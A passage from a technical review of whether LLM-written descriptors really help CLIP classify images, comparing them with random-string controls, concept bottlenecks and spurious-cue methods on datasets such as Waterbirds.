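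| Description | Hen images | Goose images | Duck images | Average lead of "hen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red comb" | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | +0.055 |
| "standing on grass" | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | +0.040 |
| "has feathers" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.005 |

The method correctly keeps "red comb" for the hen and drops "has feathers". It also keeps "standing on grass", because a background that is correlated with the class in the training images can distinguish the class as well as a body part can.

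The next table gives average accuracy over seven datasets with ViT-B/32. For each dataset, Ma and colleagues report results at the value of $w$ that works best. A very large $w$ gives the same accuracy as the class name alone, so even useless descriptions can hardly score below the first row.

| Descriptions added to the name | Average of seven | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
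| None | 50.6 | 61.9 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3's list for the class | 51.2 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3's descriptors, assigned at random | 50.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Five selected from GPT-3's descriptors | 54.0 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| Five selected from a random pool | 51.7 | 62.2 | 52.3 | 66.1 |

GPT-3's unselected descriptor lists add 0.6 points on average, and 0.1 on ImageNet, when the class name isn't repeated. Selection raises the average gain to 3.4 points. Much of that comes from EuroSAT, where the gain is 9.0 points, but this is also the least reliable result. EuroSAT has no separate training images, and Ma and colleagues "arbitrarily" used 1,000 images per class for selection, so they may have chosen the descriptions using some of the test images.

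The last row is a good control because it uses the same number of texts, selected in the same way. Ma and colleagues list its pool only as "random", which presumably means meaningless strings. The random pool gives about a third of the average gain, and nearly all of the gain on flowers (3.3 of 3.6 points). GPT-3's phrases do clearly better than the random pool on textures, satellite images and birds. Selection alone therefore explains part of the improvement and the content of the phrases explains part, in proportions that differ a lot between datasets.

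The selected phrases can be false of the class. In examples from Ma and colleagues, the Eastern Towhee, a black or brown bird with rusty sides, gets "greenish upperparts", and the texture "crosshatched" gets "often surrounded by loose debris". Such a phrase may help CLIP tell three classes apart, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the reason for the decision.

### How much of the 50% comes from the shortlist?

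Ma and colleagues also set $w$ to zero. On ImageNet, descriptions assigned at random then score 0.08%, descriptions that Llama 3, an open language model, wrote for each class score 11.65%, and selected descriptions score 50.10%.

But the selected descriptions are used only to choose among three classes already shortlisted by class name. The names therefore rule out 997 of the 1,000 classes, even though they have no weight in the final score. Names alone rank the right class first for 61.87% of the images, so the shortlist contains it at least that often, and a random guess among the three would be right for at least a third of that, or 20.6% of the images. The table repeats the calculation for other datasets.

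| Dataset | Name alone | Guessing among three, at least | Language model's lists | Random lists | Selected descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9 | 20.6 | 11.7 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 44.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.7 | 17.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 41.5 |
| Describable Textures | 43.1 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 2.5 | 43.1 |
| Flowers102 | 62.8 | 20.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 51.5 |

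The random lists score about as well as guessing among *all* the classes, so they can't have been tested with the shortlist. The language model's lists can't have been either, at least on the four datasets where they score below the third column. The rise from 11.7% to 50.1% therefore reflects both better descriptions and a far easier task, and the easier task could account for a large part of it.

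The descriptions add some information beyond the shortlist. If the right class were among the three for 80% of the images (an assumed figure), guessing among them would be correct for 27% of all images. When the right class was on the shortlist, the selected descriptions would identify it 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the class names. On every dataset in the table except textures, taking the first name on the shortlist would be more accurate than using the descriptions.

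Ma and colleagues checked whether the shortlist explains their gains. They gave GPT-3's lists the same three candidates and found almost no change, with 61.99% on ImageNet either way. But they ran this check with the best weight on the name, where the name already decides most cases and the winner is nearly always one of the three anyway. The check therefore doesn't show whether the shortlist explains the results at $w = 0$, where it matters most.

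The method also needs many labelled images, with 732 per class used for ImageNet. Far fewer can still help. On CUB, with the class name back in every prompt, accuracy was 54.0% with five images per class and 55.9% with 29, compared with 51.7% for the name alone. On ImageNet, again with the name in every prompt, Ma and colleagues' best result is 63.5% with 50 descriptions per class, while WaffleCLIP gets 63.3% with 30 random strings and no labelled images.

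### Descriptions that separate confusable classes

While the methods above choose among existing phrases, Esfandiarpoor and Bach use the language model to generate better ones, without labelled images. Their method, FuDD, first uses ordinary prompts to find the classes that CLIP might confuse for a given image, such as the ten it scores as most similar. For each pair of classes, GPT-3.5 names visual differences and, for each difference, writes one caption per class. CLIP then chooses among these classes using the new captions, which still contain the class names.

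One pair of captions gives the black-footed albatross "a yellow bill" and the Laysan albatross "a pink bill". But the black-footed albatross has a dark bill, so asking for differences doesn't guarantee correct ones.

Over 12 datasets, FuDD beats ordinary GPT-3.5 descriptors by an average of 1.4 points with ViT-B/32 and 2.4 points with a larger backbone. The gain with the larger backbone is 14 points on EuroSAT, and without that dataset the average is about 1.4 points.

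Esfandiarpoor and Bach tested whether the differences themselves matter by comparing these captions with captions about attributes that don't separate the confusable classes. Both kinds are about the right class and contain its name. The captions about differences did better on all nine datasets, by 1.0 points on average with ViT-B/32. The margin was 2.6 points on textures and almost zero on aircraft. Esfandiarpoor and Bach also made both sets large by rewriting every caption with about 80 different openings, such as "a snapshot of". This makes any difference in the sets' sizes less important but doesn't remove it.

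This is good evidence that the choice of attributes matters when the name is present, but the control is not random text. FuDD also beats WaffleCLIP, which does use random text, on seven of eight datasets with ResNet-50, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 4.3 on textures. However, Ma and colleagues count up to 1,842 descriptions per class for FuDD and 30 for WaffleCLIP. Using more than 30 random strings seems to help little, so I doubt the difference in number explains all of FuDD's lead, but none of these papers reports a comparison with equal numbers.

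In a smaller test, Esfandiarpoor and Bach examined descriptions of satellite images by Llama 2, an open model. They judged 82% of the descriptions correct, but only 19% of the pairs helpful for telling the two classes apart. After they trained Llama 2 on GPT-3.5's ImageNet descriptions, these figures rose to 91% and 48%, and EuroSAT accuracy with the larger backbone rose from 37.8% to 61.2%. A single plain template scores 56.8%, so the original descriptions lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points even though most were correct.

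### Evolved descriptions

Two further methods improve descriptions by trial and error. A language model proposes changes, CLIP classifies labelled images with the new descriptions, and the best versions go into the next round.

Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024), in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, never give the language model a class name. The search starts from text unrelated to the classes, and Llama 2 receives only earlier lists of attributes, ordered by how well they worked. The final prompts contain no class names either, so the results test descriptions fitted to images without help from names. The table gives their average results with ViT-B/32 on five families of similar species, such as lichens and wild ryes.

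| Text for each species | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's attributes, no name | 21.7 |
| Species name | 27.9 |
| Species name with GPT-3's attributes | 29.6 |
| Evolved attributes, no name | 50.1 |

Each family has five or six species, so random guessing is about 19% accurate, and GPT-3's attributes alone do barely better. The evolved attributes do far better than the species names, which CLIP has barely learned for such species. This is the strongest name-free result for attributes because the method uses no names or shortlist at any stage.

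However, the test sets seem to be tiny. The reported percentages are consistent with 50 images for most families and 60 for lichens, and with 50 images, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. An improvement this large across five families is unlikely to be luck, but the results for single families are imprecise. The comparison also mixes methods that use labelled images with methods that don't. Chiquier and colleagues did include one rival that uses the labels, a gradient-descent search for the best input tokens, which averaged 24.7%. But they did not include a control that evolved or selected from an equal number of random strings.

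*LLMs as Visual Explainers* (Han, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the class names and uses GPT-4 to write 30 descriptors per class. In each of ten rounds, GPT-4 then revises up to 15 of them using feedback on which classes CLIP confuses. On nine datasets with ViT-B/32, the plain template averages 61.7%, WaffleCLIP 64.0%, DCLIP 64.2% and the revised descriptors 68.1%. On ImageNet, the revised descriptors beat WaffleCLIP by 1.7 points. Without the feedback, accuracy on flowers falls from 71.3% to 68.3%, so the extra rounds of writing alone do not produce the full gain.

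The number of texts may be about equal here, since WaffleCLIP also uses 30 by default, but Han and colleagues don't say how many strings they used. Even with equal numbers, the control would be incomplete, because only the evolved descriptors were developed using labelled images. Liao and colleagues' search for chains of unrelated words shows that labels can improve meaningless text too. A fair control would search among random strings using the same images and number of rounds.

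Descriptors that Han and colleagues evolved with ViT-B/32 also raise ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points on three other backbones, so the gain doesn't depend on quirks of a single image encoder. However, all four are CLIP models and may share biases from their training captions.

Descriptions fitted to labelled images also pick up other things that correlate with the class. Among the wild ryes in Chiquier and colleagues' study, only squirreltail commonly grows in dry places, and the attributes evolved for it are names of desert plants. A person reading those attributes can at least see that the classifier has learned the habitat rather than the grass itself.

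## What does CLIP respond to in a description, and do descriptor scores explain its decisions?

Removing or swapping text shows whether a given descriptor affects CLIP. Researchers can also search for the text that CLIP scores highest for each class and read it. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) did this in *If CLIP Could Talk* for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 backbone and for six other image-and-text models, including ALIGN and SigLIP.

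### Training a language model to raise the score

They used reinforcement learning on Mistral-7B, a small open language model, which answered 25 questions about each class. For a description $d$ of class $c$, the reward was

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \tau \cos\big(f(x), g(d)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $X_c$ is a set of images of the class, $\tau$ is a constant and $\beta$ is a weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. The last term penalises Mistral for drifting far from its original behaviour, which keeps the descriptions readable. After training, Mistral wrote 25 descriptions per class, and the classifier averaged over them.

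ChatGPT then labeled a description as informative if it gave any fact about the class beyond its name, and as visual if the fact concerned appearance. Its labels agreed with a manual check 86% of the time for "informative" and 88% for "visual".

The descriptions beat OpenAI's 80 hand-written templates in 33 of the 42 combinations of seven models and six datasets. In 10 of those 33, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative, and the rest were phrases like "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. Five of those 10 cases involved SigLIP. As Mistral trained on SigLIP's scores, its text about Chihuahuas changed from a description of their size and large ears to an anecdote about a pet called Huey who had died. When it trained on CLIP's scores instead, it still described a small dog with a smooth coat at the end of training.

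In the other 23 cases, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested the two kinds of description separately. Informative descriptions alone beat the templates in 19 cases, and uninformative ones clearly did so in 16. The table shows the results for CLIP.

| Dataset | 80 templates | All 25 descriptions | Uninformative only | Informative only | Visual facts only | Non-visual facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
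| Flowers102 | 63.31 | 73.65 | 72.19 | 73.77 | 66.92 | 73.54 |
| Oxford Pets | 84.68 | 88.34 | 87.49 | 87.90 | 86.18 | 87.35 |
| CUB (birds) | 51.48 | 53.54 | 46.50 | 52.88 | 53.40 | 50.36 |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.59 | 61.49 | 60.71 | 60.34 | 55.79 | 60.56 |
| Aircraft | 21.36 | 22.89 | 23.58 | 22.17 | – | – |
| Stanford Cars | 60.15 | 60.88 | 60.17 | 59.74 | – | – |

On flowers, facts about appearance raise accuracy over the templates by 3.6 points, and facts about things like habitat or plant family raise it by 10.2. Among these datasets, facts about appearance do best only on birds.

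These differences may come partly from how many descriptions each column averages over. On CUB, only about four of the 25 descriptions per class are uninformative, and on flowers only about five give visual facts.

It is also unclear whether CLIP responds to the habitat. Nearly all the non-visual examples that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues print also name the broad category, as in "The bobolink, is a North American bird". CLIP may be responding to the word "bird", as it did to the broad concepts in Roth and colleagues' experiments. This is likely for flowers, which have ambiguous names such as "bird of paradise" and "bishop of Llandaff". Testing a prompt that added only "flower" would have separated the two explanations.

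The preferred texts differ between models. In a sample of flower descriptions, those for CLIP mostly mention plant family and size, while those for ALIGN mention parts and colours. Each model is more accurate with its own texts, but with ALIGN's texts CLIP still keeps almost two thirds of its gain on flowers (69.8% accuracy, against 73.7% with its own) and hardly any on birds.

### Preferred text and decisions

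A high-scoring text does not necessarily determine the class. The reward measures only the similarity to images of the right class, and a phrase can raise that while raising the similarity to wrong classes even more. Liao and colleagues' phrase "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" did this on ImageNet, and accuracy fell.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues guard against the problem by analysing only the cases where accuracy rose. The rise shows that the descriptions work as a set, but they could work for reasons other than the attributes a reader notices in them. The comparison with templates is also uneven, because the reward used up to 256 images of each class and the templates used none. The experiment provides little evidence about how CLIP decides with ordinary prompts, which don't contain these descriptions.

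Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran one small test that avoids most of these difficulties. On Stanford Dogs, they added "Click to enlarge." to a single template for every breed. SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's fell from 58.5% to 58.3%. The test involves no averaging and the phrase contains no information about dogs, so SigLIP's gain must come from how the phrase changes its encoding of the breed names. They suspect that SigLIP's training data is responsible, since software read many of its captions off the images.

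### Changing the label and the descriptor separately

In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much CLIP's score depends on each part of the prompt. They compared prompts whose descriptor fits the class ("a bird with a red beak") with prompts whose descriptor doesn't ("a bird with blue wheels"). They also compared the right class name with wrong ones. The scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

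| Dataset | Fitting descriptor | Mismatched descriptor | Difference | Difference between right and wrong class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (objects) | 23.87 | 23.08 | 0.79 | 9.04 |
| Describable Textures | 21.86 | 21.34 | 0.52 | 3.40 |
| Oxford Pets | 26.50 | 26.41 | 0.09 | 10.18 |
| EuroSAT | 18.60 | 18.52 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Aircraft | 23.72 | 23.70 | 0.02 | 4.16 |
| Flowers102 | 26.28 | 26.38 | −0.10 | 7.69 |
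| **Average** | | | **0.23** | **5.91** |

On average, the class name affects CLIP's score about 25 times as much as the descriptor does. When CLIP turns scores into probabilities, the descriptor's average lead of 0.23 makes one text about 1.3 times as likely as another, while the class name's lead of 5.91 makes it about 370 times as likely. On flowers, the wrong descriptors score slightly higher than the right ones.

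These averages understate how much a descriptor can matter in a close decision. The last column compares the right name with wrong names in general, and most of those are easy to rule out. If "hen" outscores "goose" by only 0.3, a descriptor that moves the score by 0.5 can change the answer. The descriptor effect is largest relative to the name effect for textures, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-3's descriptors help more than random strings on textures.

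Xue and colleagues also tested accuracy on three datasets with three backbones. It averaged 78.2% with class names alone and 24.3% with descriptors alone, a drop similar to the one on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 15.5%. In a third test, CLIP had to pick one prompt from a mixture of matching and mismatched pairs of class names and descriptors. It got both the class name and the descriptor right 2.3% of the time.

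The 5% score on Oxford Pets is poor, but it is about twice what CLIP would get by choosing descriptors at random. The dataset has 37 breeds, and CLIP identifies the breed correctly 88% of the time when given names alone. If it did equally well here and then chose at random among all the breeds' descriptors, it would score about 2.4%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also be true, because a descriptor listed for one breed, such as a short coat, also fits many others. The similarity scores are better evidence that descriptors have little influence.

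### Matching descriptors to crops

Xue and colleagues attribute the weakness to CLIP's training on whole images with whole captions, and propose matching descriptions to parts of the image instead. Their method takes nine random crops, each covering between 10% and 75% of the image, and nine descriptions per class. For each class, it matches crops with descriptions so that the total distance is as small as possible, where the distance between a crop and a description is 1 minus their cosine similarity. It then picks the class with the smallest total. A crop of a bird's head, for example, could be matched with the description of its beak.

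With a ResNet-50 backbone, average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 58.8% to 60.6%. The next table shows the results of adding the parts of the method one at a time.

| Method | Aircraft | UCF101 (actions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 17.28 | 61.46 | 58.18 |
| With descriptions | 17.16 | 61.99 | 60.02 |
| With descriptions, averaging over crops | 18.86 | 61.99 | 61.17 |
| With descriptions, matched to crops | 19.11 | 62.32 | 61.31 |

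Matching, the step that should connect a described part with the part in the picture, adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On aircraft and ImageNet, most of the gain from crops comes from averaging them, which may just reduce errors on the image side as prompt ensembles do on the text side. Xue and colleagues don't report running the method with random strings in place of the descriptions, which would show whether the crops make CLIP more responsive to the content of the descriptions.

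### What a descriptor score contains

DCLIP's score for a class is the average of its descriptor scores, so one can state exactly how much each descriptor contributed. Menon and Vondrick go further and take a high score to mean that CLIP saw the attribute. The difference is easiest to see with some made-up scores for a photograph of a tiger:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "tiger, which has black stripes" | 30.3 |
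| "tiger, which has a long tail" | 30.0 |
| "tiger, which has blue wheels" | 29.8 |
| "lion, which has black stripes" | 24.5 |

Only about half a point of the 30.3 depends on the stripes. The rest is there whatever the descriptor is, so the wheels descriptor scores almost as high. DCLIP would show the user the top two rows, which both look like strong support for "tiger".

The half point may not come from visible stripes either. Captions that mention stripes often go with pictures of tigers, so the word could raise the score of any tiger photograph, including one where a bush hides the animal's flank. Painting over the stripes would show whether the score depends on them. Even if it does, the stripes may not have decided the class, because "tiger" might have won by five points without them.

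### Concept bottleneck models

Removing the class name from the prompts gets rid of the largest confounder. A concept bottleneck model does this by design. It first scores an image on a list of concepts that people can read, then predicts the class from those scores alone. When CLIP supplies the concept scores, the class score is

$$s(c,x) = \sum_{k} w_{c,k}\,\phi(d_k,x)$$

where $d_k$ is a concept and $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for class $c$, usually learned from labelled images.

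Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built such a model, LaBo, with concepts from GPT-3. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, another language model splits them into short phrases, and a program removes the class names. The method then keeps 50 phrases per class, favouring those that CLIP associates with few classes and that together cover a range of appearances. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reaches 85.7% accuracy with all the training images, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the image embeddings. With one training image per class, LaBo reaches 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%.

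Like Menon and Vondrick, Yang and colleagues prefer a built-in explanation to one added afterwards, because a bottleneck makes the classifier base its decision on the stated concepts. This argument assumes that a concept's score reflects whether the image shows that concept, which they tested. For each of the most heavily weighted concepts in a sample of classes, annotators looked at ten images of the class and the ten images in the dataset that CLIP matched best with the concept, and selected the ones that the concept's text described.

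On average, the concept fitted 24.0% of the images of its own class but only 14.1% of CLIP's best matches. With randomly chosen concepts, the figure for best matches rose to 22.5%, and the model's accuracy fell by less than a point. Selecting the concepts therefore improved accuracy slightly but made them much worse labels for what CLIP responds to.

The ratings are probably somewhat too low. A correct feature can be out of view, some images were tiny, and pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time. But some top concepts are wrong. One of the top three for "horse" is a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably came from the list for a truck.

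### How meaningless concepts can work

Gare and colleagues' test with random strings showed that a score can help a classifier without measuring any concept. Suppose an image embedding had two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and two random phrases gave the scores $2p+q$ and $p-q$. Neither score means anything to a reader, but their sum is $3p$, so a trained final layer can recover $p$ and then $q$, and classify as well as it could from the embedding.

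In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's attribute scores for CUB, then replaced each GPT-3 attribute with one to five random English words. With 512 attributes, matching the number of dimensions in a ViT-B/32 embedding, the random words did as well as GPT-3's attributes, but with 64 they did much worse. Good accuracy is therefore better evidence that the attributes mean something when the list is short. Yan and colleagues also developed a method for finding short lists, and its list of 32 attributes separates the 200 bird species with 60.3% accuracy.

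Yan and colleagues found that a classifier using human annotators' labels for CUB's 312 attributes was 47.4% accurate, while one using CLIP's scores for human-written attributes was 52.6% accurate. They conclude that the human labels are noisy, which is likely. But CLIP's score for "red bill" may also carry other information about the bird, making it a better predictor of the species than the bill's colour. If so, a reader who takes the score as a measure of how red the bill is would be misled.

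Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept layer faithful if its outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images the model classifies. They prove that, under certain assumptions, random concepts can reproduce the original classifier's predictions exactly. If the embeddings vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random concepts are enough, and $m$ may be far smaller than the number of embedding dimensions. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than equally large ones with random concepts.

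In the method Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, a model such as CLIP labels the concepts in the training images, and a linear layer learns to predict those labels from another network's embeddings. They used a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes, for which the true concepts are known, and compared a trained final layer with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class.

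| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained layer | Classes correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another encoder) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (a text-guided object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer almost always predicts the right class, even when nearly half of the concepts are wrong. With Grounding DINO, 85% of the concepts are correct, but the fixed rule does barely better than guessing. The detector rarely found the concepts, and its concept accuracy is high because "absent" is the right answer for most concepts in most images.

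The top row shows that random labelling errors do little harm. What matters is whether the errors depend on something in the image. If $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the label given and $c^*(x)$ the true one, the learned concept stays faithful when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every number $f_j(x)$ in the embedding. Random errors satisfy this because they cancel out. A labeller that reports a boat wherever there is water does not, and the concept called "boat" will partly detect water.

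Plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that CLIP trained on, so the exact figures are weak evidence about birds or dogs. DCLIP also has no trained final layer that could decode meaningless scores, since it averages each class's descriptor scores with fixed weights. But the class name has a similar effect to a trained layer, because it adds information about the class to every score regardless of the attribute. Without the name, DCLIP resembles the fixed rule in the table, and the accuracy of GPT-3's lists also falls sharply.

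### Scoring the label and the reason together

Some researchers have responded by requiring models to predict the reasons for a label as well as the label itself. *ECOR* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP to predict the reasons first and then the class given those reasons. In *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, Rasekh and Kazemi Ranjbar (2025) provide images annotated with several correct reasons for the label, and score models on both the label and the reasons. They note that earlier datasets gave only one reason per image, often a wrong one, so a model could lose marks for naming a different feature that was just as visible.

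Such a benchmark would catch a classifier that gives wheels as a reason for labelling an image "tiger". It can't show that the stated reason produced the label, since a model could recognise the tiger from the whole image and then list attributes that tigers usually have. Showing that the reason produced the label again requires changing the attribute.

### Auditing and editing

Descriptors could be useful even if their scores are poor explanations, because two of their uses don't require CLIP to have detected the attribute. A person can read DCLIP's lists before using them and notice that the one for "Vespa" describes a wasp, which they couldn't do with a vector of 512 numbers. Yan and colleagues point out that a user can also correct a wrong prediction by changing the attribute scores that caused it.

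Editing descriptors has a limited effect, however, as long as the class name stays in the prompt. If a class has ten descriptors and rewriting one changes that prompt's score by 0.5, about the size of the descriptor effect on textures, the class average changes by only 0.05. CLIP may also still associate the word "wedding" with tuxedos after "tuxedo" is deleted from that class's descriptors.

Editing a description should affect the prediction more if the model has to find the attribute in a particular place. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the class name with descriptions of body parts, detects those parts in the image, and compares each description with its own part. The beak score therefore comes from the region detected as the beak. When the class names are unknown, its reported accuracy is ten times CLIP's, and users can define a new classifier by rewriting the text,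 without retraining. With training, the method reaches 88.8% on CUB. It needs a part detector and a list of parts, which is practical for birds and dogs but harder for ImageNet, whose classes include churches, burritos and buckles.

Audits of a descriptor list are also limited because fixing the descriptors in advance makes it harder to discover other features the classifier uses, including spurious ones, as *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023) points out. In DCLIP, if the list for a duck mentions only its bill and feathers, the user sees only those two scores, even when the lake in the background has raised both. The paper instead proposes training a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and then approximating its weights with a combination of word embeddings, so that words nobody thought to list can receive large weights.

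## Do descriptors reduce reliance on spurious cues such as the background?

Menon and Vondrick expected descriptors to make CLIP use the intended features, but none of the eight datasets on which they measured accuracy separates an object from its usual surroundings. The Waterbirds dataset does, and because it has only two classes, we can write out what new text would have to change.

### What new text would have to change

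Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $g$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. In a simplified model, the score of "waterbird" minus the score of "landbird" is

$$w_b\,b + w_g\,g + k$$

where $w_b$ and $w_g$ are the weights that the difference between the two class vectors gives to the bird and the background, and $k$ is a general preference for one class. A positive result means "waterbird". The numbers below are invented, in thousandths of a cosine, with wrong answers in bold.

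| Effect of the text | $w_b$ | $w_g$ | $k$ | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 10 | 15 | 0 | −25 | **+5** | +25 | **−5** |
| Adds "lives near water" to "waterbird" | 10 | 20 | 0 | −30 | **+10** | +30 | **−10** |
| Weakens the background | 10 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −5 | +15 | +5 |
| Strengthens the bird | 18 | 15 | 0 | −33 | −3 | +33 | +3 |
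| Favours "waterbird" everywhere | 10 | 15 | 8 | −17 | **+13** | +33 | +3 |

With class names alone, the background outweighs the bird, and the classifier gets both of the rarer groups wrong (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). New text fixes this only if it reduces the background's weight relative to the bird's. Adding "lives near water" makes both errors worse, even though it is true of waterbirds. The last row shows the trap described at the start of the report. The classifier now gets waterbirds on land right, but neither weight has changed, and landbirds on water are further from the right answer.

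Random strings have no obvious way to improve the ratio of the two weights. Both classes share the same strings, so the strings can have an effect only by interacting with the class names. Averaging also keeps whatever all the prompts for a class have in common. If the text encoder partly represents "waterbird" as water, averaging won't remove that component, because every prompt for the class includes the word.

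Better class vectors exist, however. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector per class on CLIP's frozen image embeddings, using a method that first guesses which training images belong to the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 84.3% with ResNet-50 and 87.2% with ViT-L/14. A classifier built from texts also uses one vector per class, so when it does much worse, the image encoder is not the only cause. Training on labels alone doesn't guarantee good vectors. Ordinary training on the same ResNet-50 embeddings gave a worst-group accuracy of 7.9%, because the background predicts the label for 95% of the training images.

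### Random strings on Waterbirds

Liu and Lu (2024), in *DoubleCCA*, tested WaffleCLIP's random text on Waterbirds. They compared "a photo of a {class name}" with versions that add random words or random characters, using four backbones. The random text raised average and worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 but did worse than the plain prompt with the other three backbones. With ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

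Liu and Lu call these toy experiments, and they are small. In their main results, the plain prompt's worst-group accuracy is 16.1% with ResNet-50 and 26.8% with ViT-B/16. These percentages match 9 and 15 correct classifications out of 56, which is the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds *training* set, so they seem to have tested on that set. If so, each image changes the accuracy by 1.8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the loss of nearly all 15 correct classifications, but Liu and Lu don't say how many random strings they used or how much the result varied between draws.

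They also report only average and worst-group accuracy for this test, so the cause is unclear. The background may have gained weight, or the constant $k$ may have shifted. A shift in $k$ could make the classifier label almost every image "landbird", which would also put worst-group accuracy near zero.

Their explanation comes from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, in which random text seems to move the two class vectors closer together for most backbones and farther apart for ViT-L/14. But distance alone can't be the reason. If the difference between the class vectors shrinks without changing direction, the gap between the two class scores shrinks in proportion for every image, and no prediction changes. The difference has to change direction, as it would if the random text weakened its bird component more than its background component.

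Liu and Lu use random text differently, with better results. Their method, DoubleCCA, passes 500 random-string prompts per class through CLIP's text encoder and through a separate sentence encoder. It finds the directions in which the two sets of outputs correlate, and uses them to combine the two encoders' vectors for each class into one. Worst-group accuracy rose with all four backbones on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds it went from 16.1% to 44.6% with ResNet-50 and from 44.6% to 51.8% with ViT-L/14, but the gain with ViT-B/16, from 26.8% to 28.6%, amounts to a single image. The number of random strings matters a great deal, since with 100 instead of 500, the ResNet-50 result was worse than unmodified CLIP's.

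None of DoubleCCA's text describes a bird, so higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with descriptors wouldn't by itself show that CLIP had responded to their meaning. The experiment would need a random control, as the accuracy experiments did.

### Boosting the bird or removing the background

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing descriptors. Its method, RoboShot, asks a language model two questions, one about the "true characteristics" of waterbirds and landbirds and one about the "biased/spurious differences" between them. The answers come in pairs, such as "short beak" and "long beak" or "water background" and "land background". For each pair, RoboShot subtracts one text embedding from the other to get a direction in the embedding space. It then amplifies the part of the image embedding that lies along the helpful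 directions and removes the part along the harmful ones.

For an image embedding $v$, a harmful direction $h$ of length 1 and a class vector $m$, the new score is

$$\big(v - (v^{\top}h)\,h\big)^{\top} m \;=\; v^{\top}\big(m - (m^{\top}h)\,h\big)$$

The right-hand side shows that removing a direction from the image has the same effect as removing it from the class vectors. RoboShot edits images, but different class vectors could produce the same decisions. Its results are therefore directly relevant to what better text might achieve.

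Adila and colleagues give a worked example in which the vector for land is the negative of the vector for water, and waterbird is the negative of landbird. A picture of a landbird on water is represented as 0.7 water plus 0.3 landbird. Each class vector is 0.4 of its usual background plus 0.6 of its bird. "Waterbird" then scores 0.10 and "landbird" −0.10, so the classifier is wrong. Suppose the harmful direction obtained from the language model is slightly off, at 0.9 water plus 0.1 landbird. Removing it from the picture's vector leaves −0.02 water and 0.22 landbird. "Landbird" now scores 0.14 and "waterbird" −0.14, so the classifier is right. The direction can be imperfect as long as removing it leaves the background component smaller than the bird component.

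They also ran the two halves of the method separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Change to the embeddings | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Boost "true characteristics" | 30.2 | 29.8 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Remove "spurious differences" | 50.4 | 35.8 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Both | 54.4 | 45.2 | 80.5 | 82.6 |

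The second row is closest to what descriptors are meant to do, since its question resembles the one Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3. It adds about 2.5 points on Waterbirds but loses more than a point on CelebA. Removing the spurious cue adds 8 to 23 points. In this experiment, using a language model to identify what to ignore helped far more than using it to identify what to look for.

Once the background is removed, boosting helps more on Waterbirds, by 4 points with ViT-B/32 and 9 with ViT-L/14. This may be because phrases about waterbirds' bodies have embeddings that point partly towards water, so boosting them also boosts the water cue unless it is removed first.

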